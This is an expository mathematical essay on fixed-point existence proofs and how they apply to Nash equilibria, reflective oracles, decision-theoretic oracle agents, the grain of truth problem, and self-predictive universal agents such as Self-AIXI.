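K meets the conditions because it consists of lists of probabilities. F(x) is non-empty because some single action does at least as well as any mixture. It is convex because a mixture of two best replies earns the same as either. The graph is closed because payoffs change continuously with the probabilities, so if xₙ converges to x, yₙ converges to y, and each yₙ is a best reply to xₙ, then no deviation can earn more than y against x. A fixed point is a profile in which every strategy is a best reply to the others, or a Nash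 equilibrium.

*Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025) notes that Nash credited David Gale with the idea of using Kakutani's theorem, and that economists soon used the same technique to prove that market equilibria exist.

Nash (1951) then gave a proof that needs only Brouwer's theorem. Its map shifts each player's strategy towards better actions instead of jumping to a best reply. An action's gain is how much more it would earn than the player's current strategy, or 0 if it would earn no more. The map adds each action's gain to its probability, then divides the result by 1 plus the sum of that player's gains. Suppose player 1 in Matching Pennies shows heads half the time against an opponent who always shows heads, and a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. Heads has a gain of 1/2 and tails has a gain of 0, so the probability of heads rises to (1/2 + 1/2)/(1 + 1/2) =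 2/3.

At an equilibrium, every gain is 0, so the map leaves every strategy unchanged. Conversely, every strategy gives positive probability to some action that earns no more than the strategy's average. That action's gain is 0, so the map lowers its probability unless all the player's gains are 0. At a fixed point no probability changes, so every player's gains are all 0 and the fixed point is an equilibrium.

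### An oracle for machines that use the same oracle

Nash's theorem starts from an explicit list of players and does not specify what they are made of. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted the players to be ordinary programs inside a world that is also a program. Such an agent has to reason about a world containing other agents that reason about it, and a reflective oracle is meant to make this possible.

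The machines in question can flip coins with any rational bias and put questions to an oracle O. A question is a pair (M, p), where M is a machine and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. The oracle answers 1 or 0, possibly at random, and each answer is independent of every other, even when the question is the same. O is reflective if it meets two conditions for every machine M that, when run with O, halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1:

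- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O answers 1 with certainty.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, O answers 0 with certainty.

If M outputs 1 with probability exactly p, O may answer 1 with any probability. This freedom makes the definition satisfiable.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

The proof by Fallenstein and colleagues has two unknowns. The first, query(M, p), is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (M, p). The second, eval(M), is meant to be the probability that M outputs 1.

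Although query determines how every machine behaves, that behaviour does not depend continuously on query. For example, suppose a machine keeps calling the oracle on the same question until it returns 1, and then outputs 1. If the oracle returns 1 with any positive probability q, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1, but if q is 0, it never outputs anything. The proof therefore treats eval as a separate unknown and relates it to query one computation step at a time.

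A candidate solution is an infinite list with an entry between 0 and 1 for every question and every machine. The entries can be numbered because there are only countably many machines and rational numbers. A sequence of lists converges if each entry converges. The set of all lists is convex, because the average of two lists is another list. It is also compact, because from any sequence of lists one can select a subsequence in which the first entry converges, then a subsequence of that in which the second entry also converges, and so on.

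The map F sends a pair (query, eval) to the set of all pairs (query′, eval′) that meet these conditions:

1. If eval(M) > p, then query′(M, p) = 1. If eval(M) < p, then query′(M, p) = 0. If eval(M) = p, then query′(M, p) can be any number from 0 to 1.
2. If M begins with an ordinary step of computation, then eval′(M) = eval(N), where N is the machine that starts from the resulting state.
3. If M begins by flipping a coin and continues as N with probability c and otherwise as N′, then eval′(M) = c·eval(N) + (1 − c)·eval(N′).
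4. If M begins by asking the oracle (L, p), and continues as N after the answer 1 and as N′ after 0, then eval′(M) = q·eval(N) + (1 − q)·eval(N′), where q = query(L, p).
5. If M has halted with output 0 or 1, then eval′(M) is that output. If it has halted with any other output, eval′(M) can be any number from 0 to 1.

F(query, eval) is non-empty and convex because the conditions either fix an entry of the new list or let it take any value in the interval, and no entry restricts another.

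To check that the graph is closed, let a sequence of pairs (query, eval) and a sequence of their permitted images (query′, eval′) both converge. Conditions 2 to 5 are equations in sums and products of entries or fixed values, so they still hold in the limit. For condition 1, if the limit of eval(M) is greater than p, then eval(M) is eventually greater than p, so query′(M, p) is eventually 1 and its limit is 1. The same reasoning applies if the limit of eval(M) is less than p. If the limit equals p, condition 1 permits any value.

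Kakutani's theorem covers only finite-dimensional spaces. Ky Fan and Glicksberg (1952) extended it to infinite-dimensional ones. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (2025) states the extended theorem for any non-empty, compact, convex subset K of a locally convex topological vector space, with the same conditions on F as before. Infinite lists of real numbers with entry-by-entry convergence form such a space, so F has a fixed point.

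It remains to show that the fixed point is a reflective oracle. Let O answer 1 to (M, p) with probability query(M, p). Following the equations for T steps shows that eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that M outputs 0 within T steps. If M halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1, both bounds approach the probability that M outputs 1 as T grows. So eval(M) equals that probability, and condition 1 becomes the definition of a reflective oracle.

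The fixed point also partly determines the oracle's answers about machines that may run forever. The oracle answers 1 if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and 0 if M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. If neither condition holds, eval(M) can take different values. For example, if q = 0, the equation for the machine that waits for the answer 1 is eval(M) = eval(M), which any number satisfies.

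Fallenstein and colleagues prove a slightly stronger theorem, in which the designer fixes the oracle's answers to some questions in advance and the oracle is reflective on all the others. The only change to the proof is that query′ must equal the chosen value for each fixed question.

### The machine that does the opposite

Let M be the machine that queries the oracle on (M, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the answer. Kleene's theorem lets M refer to itself. Ordinary prediction would lead to a contradiction here, but a reflective oracle has exactly one consistent way to answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

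- If 1 − q > 1/2, the oracle must answer 1 with certainty. Then q = 1 and 1 − q = 0, which contradicts the assumption.
- If 1 − q < 1/2, the oracle must answer 0 with certainty. Then q = 0 and 1 − q = 1, which is also a contradiction.

So 1 − q = 1/2, and the oracle answers 1 half the time. M still outputs the opposite of every answer, but each answer is random and indicates only that M's probability of outputting 1 isn't clearly above or below 1/2.

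The oracle's answer can also be a biased coin flip. If the machine asks whether its probability of outputting 1 exceeds 0.9 and does the opposite, the same argument gives 1 − q = 0.9, so the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.9 and the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.1. Another machine might ask twice whether its probability of outputting 1 exceeds 1/2, and output 1 only if both answers are 0. The two answers are independent, so (1 − q)² = 1/2, and q is about 0.293, which is irrational even though the machine uses only rational numbers.

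### An agent that asks one question

Causal decision theory ranks actions by the outcomes they would cause. To build an agent that follows it, the designer supplies a program W(a) that simulates the world with the agent's output replaced by the action a. W can include chance, uncertainty about the laws of physics, and other agents, as long as it halts with probability 1. A utility function gives each outcome a value from 0 to 1.

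If the agent ran W many times and averaged the results, it could start an endless chain of simulations, because W may contain another agent that does the same. The agent therefore sends the oracle the query (E, 1/2), as in the earlier Matching Pennies example, and takes the answer as its action. The auxiliary program E runs W(1) and W(0) only once each. If the outcomes have utilities u₁ and u₀, E outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. This probability, averaged over the simulations' possible outcomes, is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility.

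Because the agent halts after this one question, other agents can safely include it in their simulations of the world. If there are more than two actions, it compares the first two, then the better of these with the next, and so on.

In the five-and-ten problem, let action 0 be taking $5 and action 1 be taking $10, with utilities 0.5 and 1. E outputs 1 with probability (1 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, so the oracle answers 1 and the agent takes the $10. No spurious proof can interfere, because E computes the value of taking $10 by putting that action into the simulation, whatever the agent actually does. However, the designer has to specify where the agent's output enters the world, a step that proof-based agents were meant to make unnecessary.

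### When oracle agents play a Nash equilibrium

Suppose that several such agents share a world, and let sᵢ be the probability that agent i takes action 1. This is also the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (Eᵢ, 1/2). Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the strategies sᵢ form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on these questions.

First suppose that the oracle is reflective on them. Its answers are independent, so the other agents' actions are independent draws from their mixed strategies, and Eᵢ compares agent i's two actions against those strategies. If action 1 is strictly better, Eᵢ outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle makes the agent take action 1 with certainty. Likewise, the agent takes action 0 with certainty if that is strictly better. If the two are equally good, every mixture is a best reply. So each agent plays a best reply to the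 others.

Conversely, suppose the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. If Eᵢ outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, action 1 is strictly better, so the agent's only best reply is to take it with certainty. The oracle then answers 1 with certainty, as reflection requires. If the probability is below 1/2, the same argument holds with the actions exchanged. If it is exactly 1/2, reflection imposes no constraint.

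The stronger existence theorem then shows that every Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game can occur. The oracle's answers to the agents' questions are fixed at the equilibrium probabilities, and the theorem guarantees that suitable answers to all other questions exist. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) accordingly describes a reflective oracle as choosing a fixed point, known to all the players, of their beliefs about each other.

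In the equilibrium of ordinary Matching Pennies, both agents show heads with probability 1/2. Suppose player 1 now gets 1 for matching on heads but only 1/2 for matching on tails, while player 2 still gets 1 when the coins differ. Let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 show heads. Player 1 expects x₂ from heads and (1 − x₂)/2 from tails, which are equal when x₂ = 1/3. If x₂ were higher, player 1 would always show heads, and player 2 would respond by always showing tails, so x₂ would be 0. If x₂ were lower, player 1 would always show tails, and x₂ would be 1. So in equilibrium x₂ = 1/3. Player 2 mixes only if both actions are equally good, which requires x₁ = 1/2.

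Both E₁ and E₂ therefore output 1 with probability exactly 1/2, but the oracle answers 1 to player 1's question half the time and to player 2's question a third of the time. Player 2 earns the same from both actions, so any probability would be a best reply for it. It must be 1/3 for player 1 to be playing a best reply too.

The independence of the answers matters because if the oracle always repeated its answer to the same question, player 2 could ask player 1's question, learn player 1's choice and show the other side. Player 1 would then lose every round.

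In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents defect, even against exact copies of themselves. W changes only the agent's own output and holds the opponent's probabilities fixed, so defecting always earns more. Two FairBots cooperate in the same game because each one's action depends on what it can prove about the other.

### Without randomizing

Each condition of Kakutani's theorem excludes a particular failure, and the machine that does the opposite is a convenient test case. For this machine, F(q) is the set of probabilities permitted for the answer 1 when its current probability is q. For a reflective oracle, F(q) is {1} if q < 1/2, {0} if q > 1/2, and [0, 1] if q = 1/2.

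If the oracle must give a definite answer at the threshold, F(1/2) becomes {0, 1}. This set is non-empty and the graph of F is still closed, so convexity is the only condition that fails, and it fails only at 1/2. But 1/2 was the only fixed point, and it does not belong to {0, 1}, so F now has no fixed point.

The standard repair is to allow random answers, which fills the gap between 0 and 1. Mixed strategies do the same in Nash's proof.

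### With an exact answer at the threshold

Suppose the oracle may randomize but must follow an exact rule for ties, such as "answer 1 if the probability is at least p". For the contrary machine, F(q) is then {1} if q ≤ 1/2 and {0} if q > 1/2, so again there is no fixed point. These sets are convex, but the graph is not closed, because values of q just above 1/2 give 0 and F(1/2) does not contain 0.

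Answering ties with a fair coin flip would work for this machine. But the machine that queries the oracle twice needs the answer 1 with probability 0.293 at the same threshold, so no single probability works for both. A reflective oracle avoids the problem because it can use a different probability for each tie.

A designer who wants a definite probability for every answer can give up some accuracy instead. The designer picks a small tolerance δ and makes the oracle's probability of answering 1 rise steadily from 0 to 1 as M's probability of outputting 1 goes from p − δ to p + δ, so the answer probabilities vary continuously. An agent that uses this oracle may choose the worse action, but only if the two expected utilities differ by less than 2δ, because E halves the difference before comparing it with the threshold.

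Forecasters face the same difficulty if the public responds abruptly. Suppose an event has probability 0.8 if the forecast is below 0.5, and 0.2 otherwise. No single forecast is correct, but a forecaster can flip a coin each day to choose between publishing 0.49 and 0.51. The average forecast is then 0.5, and the event happens on half of all days.

This is a weaker kind of accuracy, since the event happens on 80% of the days with a forecast of 0.49. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, defines it precisely with a collection of tests. Each test multiplies the difference between outcome and forecast by a weight that may depend on the forecast, and the forecasts pass if the average product is close to 0. In the example, the difference averages 0.31 on days with a forecast of 0.49 and −0.31 on the other days. These differences nearly cancel in any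 test that gives nearly equal weight to nearly equal forecasts.

Perdomo proved that a forecaster can use data to find randomized forecasts that pass a chosen collection of tests, even if the forecaster doesn't know how the public responds and the response is discontinuous. For many collections, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. But Perdomo also constructed a case in which a forecast passes every such test and explains none of the variation in outcomes.

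### With a non-convex set of strategies

Suppose that player 1 in ordinary Matching Pennies has a faulty randomizing device, which can show heads with any probability except those strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. Player 2 can use any probability. Since player 1 can't show heads with probability 1/2, player 2 always has a single best reply, either heads every time or tails every time. But if player 2 always shows heads, player 1 does too, and player 2 switches to tails. If player 2 always shows tails, player 1 does too, and player 2 switches back to heads. The game therefore has no equilibrium, even though payoffs are continuous and each player has a best reply to every strategy of the other.

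Player 1 can fix this by flipping a separate coin to choose between the settings 0.4 and 0.6. Randomizing over strategies fills in the missing ones, which here restores the equilibrium at 1/2.

Reflective oracles raise a similar but less obvious problem. Suppose player 1 flips a fair coin, and player 2 asks the oracle whether player 1's probability of heads exceeds 1/2. If the answer is 0, player 2 makes move 3. If the answer is 1, player 2 asks again, then makes move 1 if the second answer is 1 and move 2 if it is 0. The oracle may answer 1 with any probability q, so moves 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities q², q(1 − q) and 1 − q.

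With q = 1, player 2 always makes move 1. With q = 1/2, player 2 makes moves 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 25%, 25% and 50%. The strategy halfway between these two has probabilities 62.5%, 12.5% and 25%. But move 1 has probability 62.5% only if q is about 0.79, and then move 2 has probability 16.6% rather than 12.5%. No oracle makes player 2 use the halfway strategy, so the strategies that oracles can produce do not form a convex set.

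A proof that there is a fixed point among these strategies would therefore fail at the convexity condition. Fallenstein and colleagues instead look for a fixed point among the oracle's answers, where q can be any value from 0 to 1.

### Agents with continuous parameters

A neural network is a list of numbers, so two networks that read each other's parameters are closer to Nash's players than to CliqueBot. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies such agents. Each player i chooses a list of parameters θᵢ from a non-empty, compact, convex set, and a continuous function maps all the players' parameters to a mixed strategy for player i. Each player's behaviour can therefore depend on the others' parameters without causing a regress, because the function takes numbers as input and doesn't have to predict behaviour. Requiring continuity excludes agents like CliqueBot,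 whose action changes abruptly when two texts stop matching.

Todorov and colleagues prove two existence results. If the players can draw their parameters at random, an equilibrium always exists. Such an equilibrium consists of probability distributions over a continuous range of parameters, so the proof uses Glicksberg's theorem. For equilibria without random draws, the proof also assumes that each player's payoff is quasiconcave in that player's own parameters, meaning that for any number c, the parameters that give a payoff of at least c form a convex set. Each player's best replies then form a convex set too, and Kakutani's theorem applies. In 1965 J. B. Rosen used the slightly stronger condition of concavity for a general class of games.

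Without quasiconcavity, a game can lack an equilibrium in which each player makes a fixed choice. In one version of Matching Pennies, players 1 and 2 choose parameters θ₁ and θ₂ between 0 and 1. Player 1 always shows heads, and player 2 shows heads with probability (θ₁ − θ₂)². Player 1 wins if the coins match, so player 1 wants the parameters to be far apart and player 2 wants them to be equal. For any fixed pair of parameters, at least one player could do better by changing theirs. When θ₂ = 1/2, player 1's best replies are 0 and 1 but nothing between them, so the set of best replies is not convex. If player 1 picks 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip and player 2 picks 1/2, neither can gain by changing, and player 1 wins a quarter of the time.

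The payoffs of neural networks are not quasiconcave in general, so the theorem guarantees only an equilibrium in randomly drawn parameters. For a particular design, one can test a candidate equilibrium directly by holding one player fixed and trying the other's alternatives. Todorov and colleagues did this for the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. Each player has a single parameter between −5 and 5, and its probability of cooperating rises with its own parameter plus γ times the opponent's.

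If γ = 1.5, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose 5 and so almost always cooperate, because a player who lowered their parameter would mainly make the opponent defect. If γ = 0.7, this isn't an equilibrium, because either player could gain about 1 by choosing a lower parameter. But players who start near the midpoint and repeatedly adjust their parameters to raise their own payoffs still move towards cooperation at γ = 0.7, as they do whenever γ exceeds 3/7.

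## Agents that predict their own behaviour

Players in a Nash equilibrium reply to strategies they already know. A player who has to learn from experience starts with a prior, which is a list of hypotheses about the opponent, each with a probability, or weight. A Bayesian learner predicts with the weighted average of its hypotheses, called a mixture, and after each observation it moves weight to the hypotheses that predicted it best.

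If a learner gives the true hypothesis weight 1/1000, its mixture of hypotheses gives every sequence of observations at least 1/1000 of its true probability. If the learner kept predicting badly, the probability it gave to the observations would eventually fall below this bound, so its predictions have to improve. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that the predictions converge to the true probabilities, even for events in the distant future.

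The guarantee requires the true environment to have positive weight in the learner's mixture, and an environment that contains the learner usually has none. Suppose the learner predicts a sequence of bits, and an opponent computes the learner's mixture and always outputs the bit that the mixture considers less likely. The opponent only has to compute what the learner computes, but it cannot be among the learner's hypotheses. The mixture gives each of the opponent's bits a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first ten bits together at most 1/1024. If the opponent had weight 1/1000, the mixture would have to give those ten bits at least 1/1000, which is a contradiction. Any other positive weight leads to the same contradiction after enough bits.

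AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Marcus Hutter, chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under a mixture over all computable environments. AIXI itself is not computable, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is not in the mixture. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually needs more computational power than its environment.

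### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior gives some weight to the strategies the others actually use and each player chooses a best reply to their beliefs. They called the condition on the priors a "grain of truth".

The condition is hard to meet because the other players are also Bayesian learners. A prior over a class of strategies gives weight to the other players' strategies only if the class contains the best replies to such priors. The grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large class with this property.

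A small example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the payoffs each round are 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. The strategy gₜ cooperates through round t and then always defects. If the opponent defects earlier, gₜ defects from the next round on. The class contains gₜ for every t, and g∞, which never defects first.

A player who faces one of these strategies only has to decide when to start defecting. Once either player defects, the opponent will defect forever, so the best reply is to defect forever too. Every best reply is therefore in the class. For example, a fairly patient player who is sure the opponent uses g₁₀ should start defecting in round 10, as g₉ does.

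Adding tit for tat breaks this property, as Leike and colleagues point out. Suppose a player defected two rounds ago and both players defected in the last round. The opponent may be using tit for tat or one of the original strategies. Cooperating once now lowers the player's payoff by 1 in this round. If the opponent uses tit for tat, cooperating now also restores cooperation and raises the player's payoff by 1 in every later round. If each round's payoff counts 0.9 times as much as the previous round's, these gains add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 9. The player should therefore cooperate if the probability of tit for tat is above 1/9. But every strategy in the enlarged class defects at this point, so the best reply is outside the class.

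A class that contains only the strategies of one Nash equilibrium trivially has a grain of truth, but the players then have nothing to learn. The class of all strategies contains every best reply, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give positive weight to every member.

### A class that contains its own learners

Fallenstein and colleagues used a version of Kakutani's theorem to prove that reflective oracles exist. These oracles make a much larger class of hypotheses possible. In 2015 Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor used them to define reflective versions of AIXI and of Solomonoff induction, which predicts by averaging over all programs, with more weight on shorter ones. The hypotheses in the reflective versions are machines that can flip coins and consult the oracle.

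The oracle's first use is to let a learner treat every machine as a hypothesis, including those that may never halt. This is needed because no program can list exactly the machines that always halt, and a machine that may run forever gives probabilities that sum to less than 1. To get probabilities that sum to 1, the learner asks the oracle whether the machine's probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow the answer to an interval of length 1/1024. The search never runs the machine, so it works even if the machine never halts. In that case the oracle determines how to fill in the missing probability.

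The mixture over these hypotheses must also be in the class. Wyeth and colleagues construct a machine Q for this purpose:

1. Q obtains its own source code, by Kleene's theorem.
2. Q uses the oracle to find the probability that Q's own completed predictions gave to the history so far. It divides by this number when it updates the weights.
3. Q adds up the weighted predictions of more and more hypotheses and draws the next symbol from the running total.
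4. If the prior weights sum to less than 1, as they do in Solomonoff induction, Q sometimes never produces a symbol. The oracle then fills in the missing probability, as it does for any other machine.

Step 2 concerns only predictions that Q made on shorter histories, so it is not circular. For any hypothesis of weight w, the completed Q gives every history at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gives it, which is the property that makes a mixture learn.

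The opponent that always contradicts the mixture is now in the class too, because it can query the oracle on whether the mixture's probability that the next bit is 1 is above 1/2, then output the opposite of the answer. The mixture's predictions must therefore converge to the opponent's true probabilities. If the mixture gave 1 any probability other than 1/2, the opponent would certainly output the less likely bit, and the mixture's prediction would be off by more than 1/2. So from some point on the mixture gives exactly 1/2, and the opponent, whose answers now come from the oracle's randomization, behaves more and more like a fair coin. The mixture still gives ten bits a probability of only 1/1024, which is now correct.

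The class also has to contain the best replies. Rewards in the distant future count for very little, so a learner can approximate the value of each action to any precision. But no approximation can confirm that two actions have exactly equal value, and the learner must still act when they do. It therefore chooses by asking the oracle a single question, as the agents of Fallenstein and colleagues do. Leike and colleagues proved that this gives an optimal strategy for every environment in the class, which the 2015 work had stated without proof. The strategy may randomize when actions tie. Deterministic optimal strategies also exist, but they are usually outside the class.

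Therefore, if these learners all use the same oracle, a computable game played by any number of them is an environment in the class, so each learner gives it positive weight.

### Learning to play an equilibrium

In 2016, Leike and colleagues wrote that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem therefore applied immediately. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, later found that this conclusion was premature. The 2016 paper constructed a class of environments but no explicit class of strategies, and it didn't prove that Kalai and Lehrer's conditions held. Leike and colleagues also wrote that every player has to know that the others are Bayesian, but this knowledge is unnecessary.

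Wyeth and colleagues provide the class and the proof. Each player knows the rules of a computable repeated game, predicts the others with the mixture that Q computes, and plays a best reply. For every ε > 0, their play almost surely ends up staying close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. In Matching Pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up showing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best reply and so has no reason of their own to randomize.

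If the players don't know the rules, a grain of truth does not guarantee that they learn to play best responses to each other. In an example from Leike and colleagues, player 1 in Matching Pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and player 2 wins one third. Both could do better, but their priors put nearly all their weight on environments in which any deviation leads to a reward of 0 forever. So neither player ever tests this belief, and both act optimally given their priors.

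In Thompson sampling, each player explores by drawing a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs, acting optimally for that hypothesis for a while, and then drawing again. Leike and colleagues proved that if all players do this, the probability that each is within ε of a best reply converges to 1 in every computable game, even if the players don't know at the start that anyone else exists. The players learn only about situations that occur, so they may still reply badly in situations they never reach. Wyeth and colleagues add that the prior weights must sum to 1, since otherwise a draw may produce no hypothesis.

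### Why two impossibility theorems do not apply

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that four properties of a class of strategies are incompatible in many repeated games, including Matching Pennies:

- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other.
- Caution and symmetry: simple changes to a strategy, such as exchanging the names of the actions, give another strategy in the class.
- Purity: there is some ε > 0 such that, for every randomizing strategy in the class, the class contains a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the randomizing one gives a probability above ε.
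- Consistency: each player always has a strategy in the class that is nearly a best reply.

Matching Pennies shows why. By consistency and purity, player 1 has a deterministic strategy s that is nearly a best reply to their beliefs. By symmetry, the class also contains a strategy for player 2 that always shows the opposite side from s. Player 1 learns to predict this strategy, but s still loses to it every round, so s was not nearly a best reply after all.

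The class built from a reflective oracle lacks purity. Wyeth and colleagues show this by listing all the machines and defining a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about what machine t would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is some machine k on the list, and the new strategy never takes the action that machine k takes in round k. So no deterministic strategy in the class can replace the new one in every round. Best replies in the class may have to randomize in the same way, and then player 2 has no fixed sequence of moves to contradict.

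Foster and Young's theorem is harder to dismiss. They add a small random real number to each payoff in Matching Pennies. A rational player randomizes only if both actions are exactly equally good, which has probability zero after this change, so the players don't randomize. If they could predict each other, one would exploit the other's fixed choice, so they must fail to learn each other's behaviour.

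Wyeth and colleagues avoid Foster and Young's conclusion in two ways. Their theorem covers only computable payoffs, so it does not allow arbitrary real changes to them. Their mixture also includes machines that may never halt. The oracle completes these machines' probabilities, which gives it enough influence over the players' beliefs to make the two actions exactly equal. Both theorems are correct. There are only countably many computable payoffs, so the games in which the players learn to predict each other have probability zero in Foster and Young's setting, where payoffs are random real numbers.

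### Self-AIXI and a missing class

AIXI chooses an action by searching through all its possible future actions. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that replaces this search with a prediction of its own behaviour. Self-AIXI has one mixture, ξ, over environments and another, ζ, over policies, which are rules for choosing actions. At each step it takes the action that would be best if it then behaved as ζ predicts.

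ζ then learns from the agent's actions. Once ζ has learned to predict an agent that looks one step ahead, choosing the best action relative to ζ amounts to looking two steps ahead, and so on. Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's expected rewards converge to AIXI's. They also tested computable approximations of the two agents in five environments, and Self-AIXI's did better in three and equally well in two.

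Catt and colleagues' proof assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy belongs to the class of policies over which ζ is a mixture. They observed that an analogous condition for environments is easy to meet, since one can add ξ to its own class. They suggested doing the same for policies and left the choice of class to future work.

Averaging ξ with itself gives ξ again, so adding it changes nothing, but adding Self-AIXI's policy π to the policy class changes ζ to (1 − w)ζ + wπ, where w is the new weight. The best action under the new mixture may be different, in which case π is no longer the agent's policy. The designer needs a fixed point, meaning a policy that is still the best reply after it is added to the class. The 2023 argument did not show that one exists.

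Wyeth and colleagues prove that the class of all strategies that machines with a given reflective oracle can compute contains a suitable ζ and a Self-AIXI policy for that ζ. As with the other best replies, the policy may randomize when actions tie.

They also found that one of the original formulas wrongly evaluates an action without updating the agent's beliefs about which policy it is following. An agent that takes an unusual action should give more weight to policies that take such actions, which affects what it expects to do next.

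### The condition that fails

The convergence proof also assumes that the agent is what Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy". This assumption concerns the gap between how well the agent could do by acting optimally and how well it would do by behaving as ζ predicts. After any action other than the agent's usual one, the expected gap must be at most 1 + α times the expected gap after the usual action, for some positive α with 1 + α < 1/γ, where γ is the per-round discount factor for future rewards. Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in some exotic classes of environments.

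An agent can keep a wrong prediction about its own behaviour if it never acts in a way that tests it. Suppose a button gives a reward of 10 on every second consecutive press, each press subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and γ is 0.9. Suppose also that ζ assigns probability close to 1 to the agent never pressing the button, even after a first press. Pressing once then seems to lose 0.1 and gain nothing, so the agent doesn't press. If it did press once, it would press again, because the reward would be only one step away. Since it never makes the first press, it never learns this.

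The condition fails here. Let V be the optimal value after one press. The optimal value before any press is 0.9V − 0.1, because the agent loses 0.1 by pressing and has to wait a round. Behaving as ζ predicts is worth almost nothing in either situation, so the gap between its value and the optimal value is about V after one press and about 0.9V − 0.1 before any. The first gap is more than 1/0.9 times the second, which is more than the condition allows.

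Wyeth and colleagues noted that nobody had proved the condition for any combination of policies and environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) then disproved the conjecture. It shows that the condition fails for mixtures with Solomonoff's prior, the standard choice for such agents, and that Self-AIXI does not always converge to optimal behaviour. The counterexample also covers agents that look any fixed number of steps ahead. An agent that looks further and further ahead over time does not need the condition.

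Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, keep the single step and add exploration by having Self-AIXI take a random action with a small probability τ. With two actions and τ = 0.1, the agent would press the button by chance in about one round in twenty. It would then press again deliberately, ζ would learn to predict the second press, and the first press would become worthwhile. Kim and Lee prove, without assuming the off-policy condition, that the agent's value eventually stays within some ε of the optimum. The random actions lose some reward, so ε depends on τ and doesn't reach zero. They still assume that the agent's policy is in its own class, so they need a class like the one Wyeth and colleagues constructed.

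The main agent in Kim and Lee's paper, AIQI, has no model of the environment. It directly predicts the total discounted reward it will receive after each action. This reward depends on its own later choices, so its class of predictors must contain a correct predictor for an agent that uses that same class. To meet this condition, Kim and Lee again propose a reflective oracle and random choices between tied actions. AIXI does not need this condition when it is the only agent, because it calculates with its optimal future actions instead of predicting them.

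### An oracle for a single mixture

Meulemans and colleagues start from agents that predict their actions and observations as one sequence. A hypothesis for such an agent is a "universe", a program that generates the agent's behaviour along with everything else. What the agent learns about its own behaviour can therefore change what it believes about others.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the oracle agents that follow causal decision theory defect even against their own copies. An embedded agent instead treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose, as evidential decision theory recommends. If it assigns probability r to its opponent making the same choice, then under the payoffs above, cooperating gives 2r on average and defecting gives r + 3(1 − r), so cooperating is better if r is above 3/4.

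These agents also need a grain of truth, since universes that contain them have to be among their hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can provide this, and they also define a new oracle for the purpose. A question to the new oracle consists of a history h, a bit b and a threshold p, and asks whether ρ(b | h) is above p. Here ρ is the mixture over all the permitted machines that use the oracle. The definition is circular:

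1. The oracle's answers determine how each machine behaves.
2. The machines' behaviour and their prior weights determine ρ.
3. ρ determines the oracle's answers, except when ρ(b | h) is exactly p, where the oracle may randomize.

Meulemans and colleagues call a mixture that satisfies all three conditions a "reflective universal inductor". They use Ky Fan's 1952 generalization of Kakutani's theorem to prove that one exists for every prior whose weights a program can approximate from below. They do not know whether a given prior has only one.

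The proof requires a cap on questions. For each bit it outputs, a machine must first compute a number N without consulting the oracle, and it may then ask at most N questions. This excludes a machine that repeats a question until the answer is 1. The behaviour of such a machine jumps when q, the probability of that answer, reaches 0. With at most N attempts, the probability of getting a 1 is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, which has no jump at q = 0. Fallenstein and colleagues dealt with the same jump without a cap.

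| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a question | Any machine that uses the oracle | One mixture over such machines |
| Number of questions | No limit | A limit for each output bit |
| Agents' priors | May differ | All the same |
| Machines that never halt | The oracle assigns their missing probability arbitrarily | Their missing probability stays out of the mixture |
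| Planning | Can be exactly optimal | Approximate, over a finite number of steps |

The new oracle treats machines that never halt more like ordinary Solomonoff induction does. This advantage is more conceptual than practical, because mixtures built from a reflective oracle also converge to correct predictions. The common prior is a stronger restriction, since it requires every agent to start with the same beliefs.

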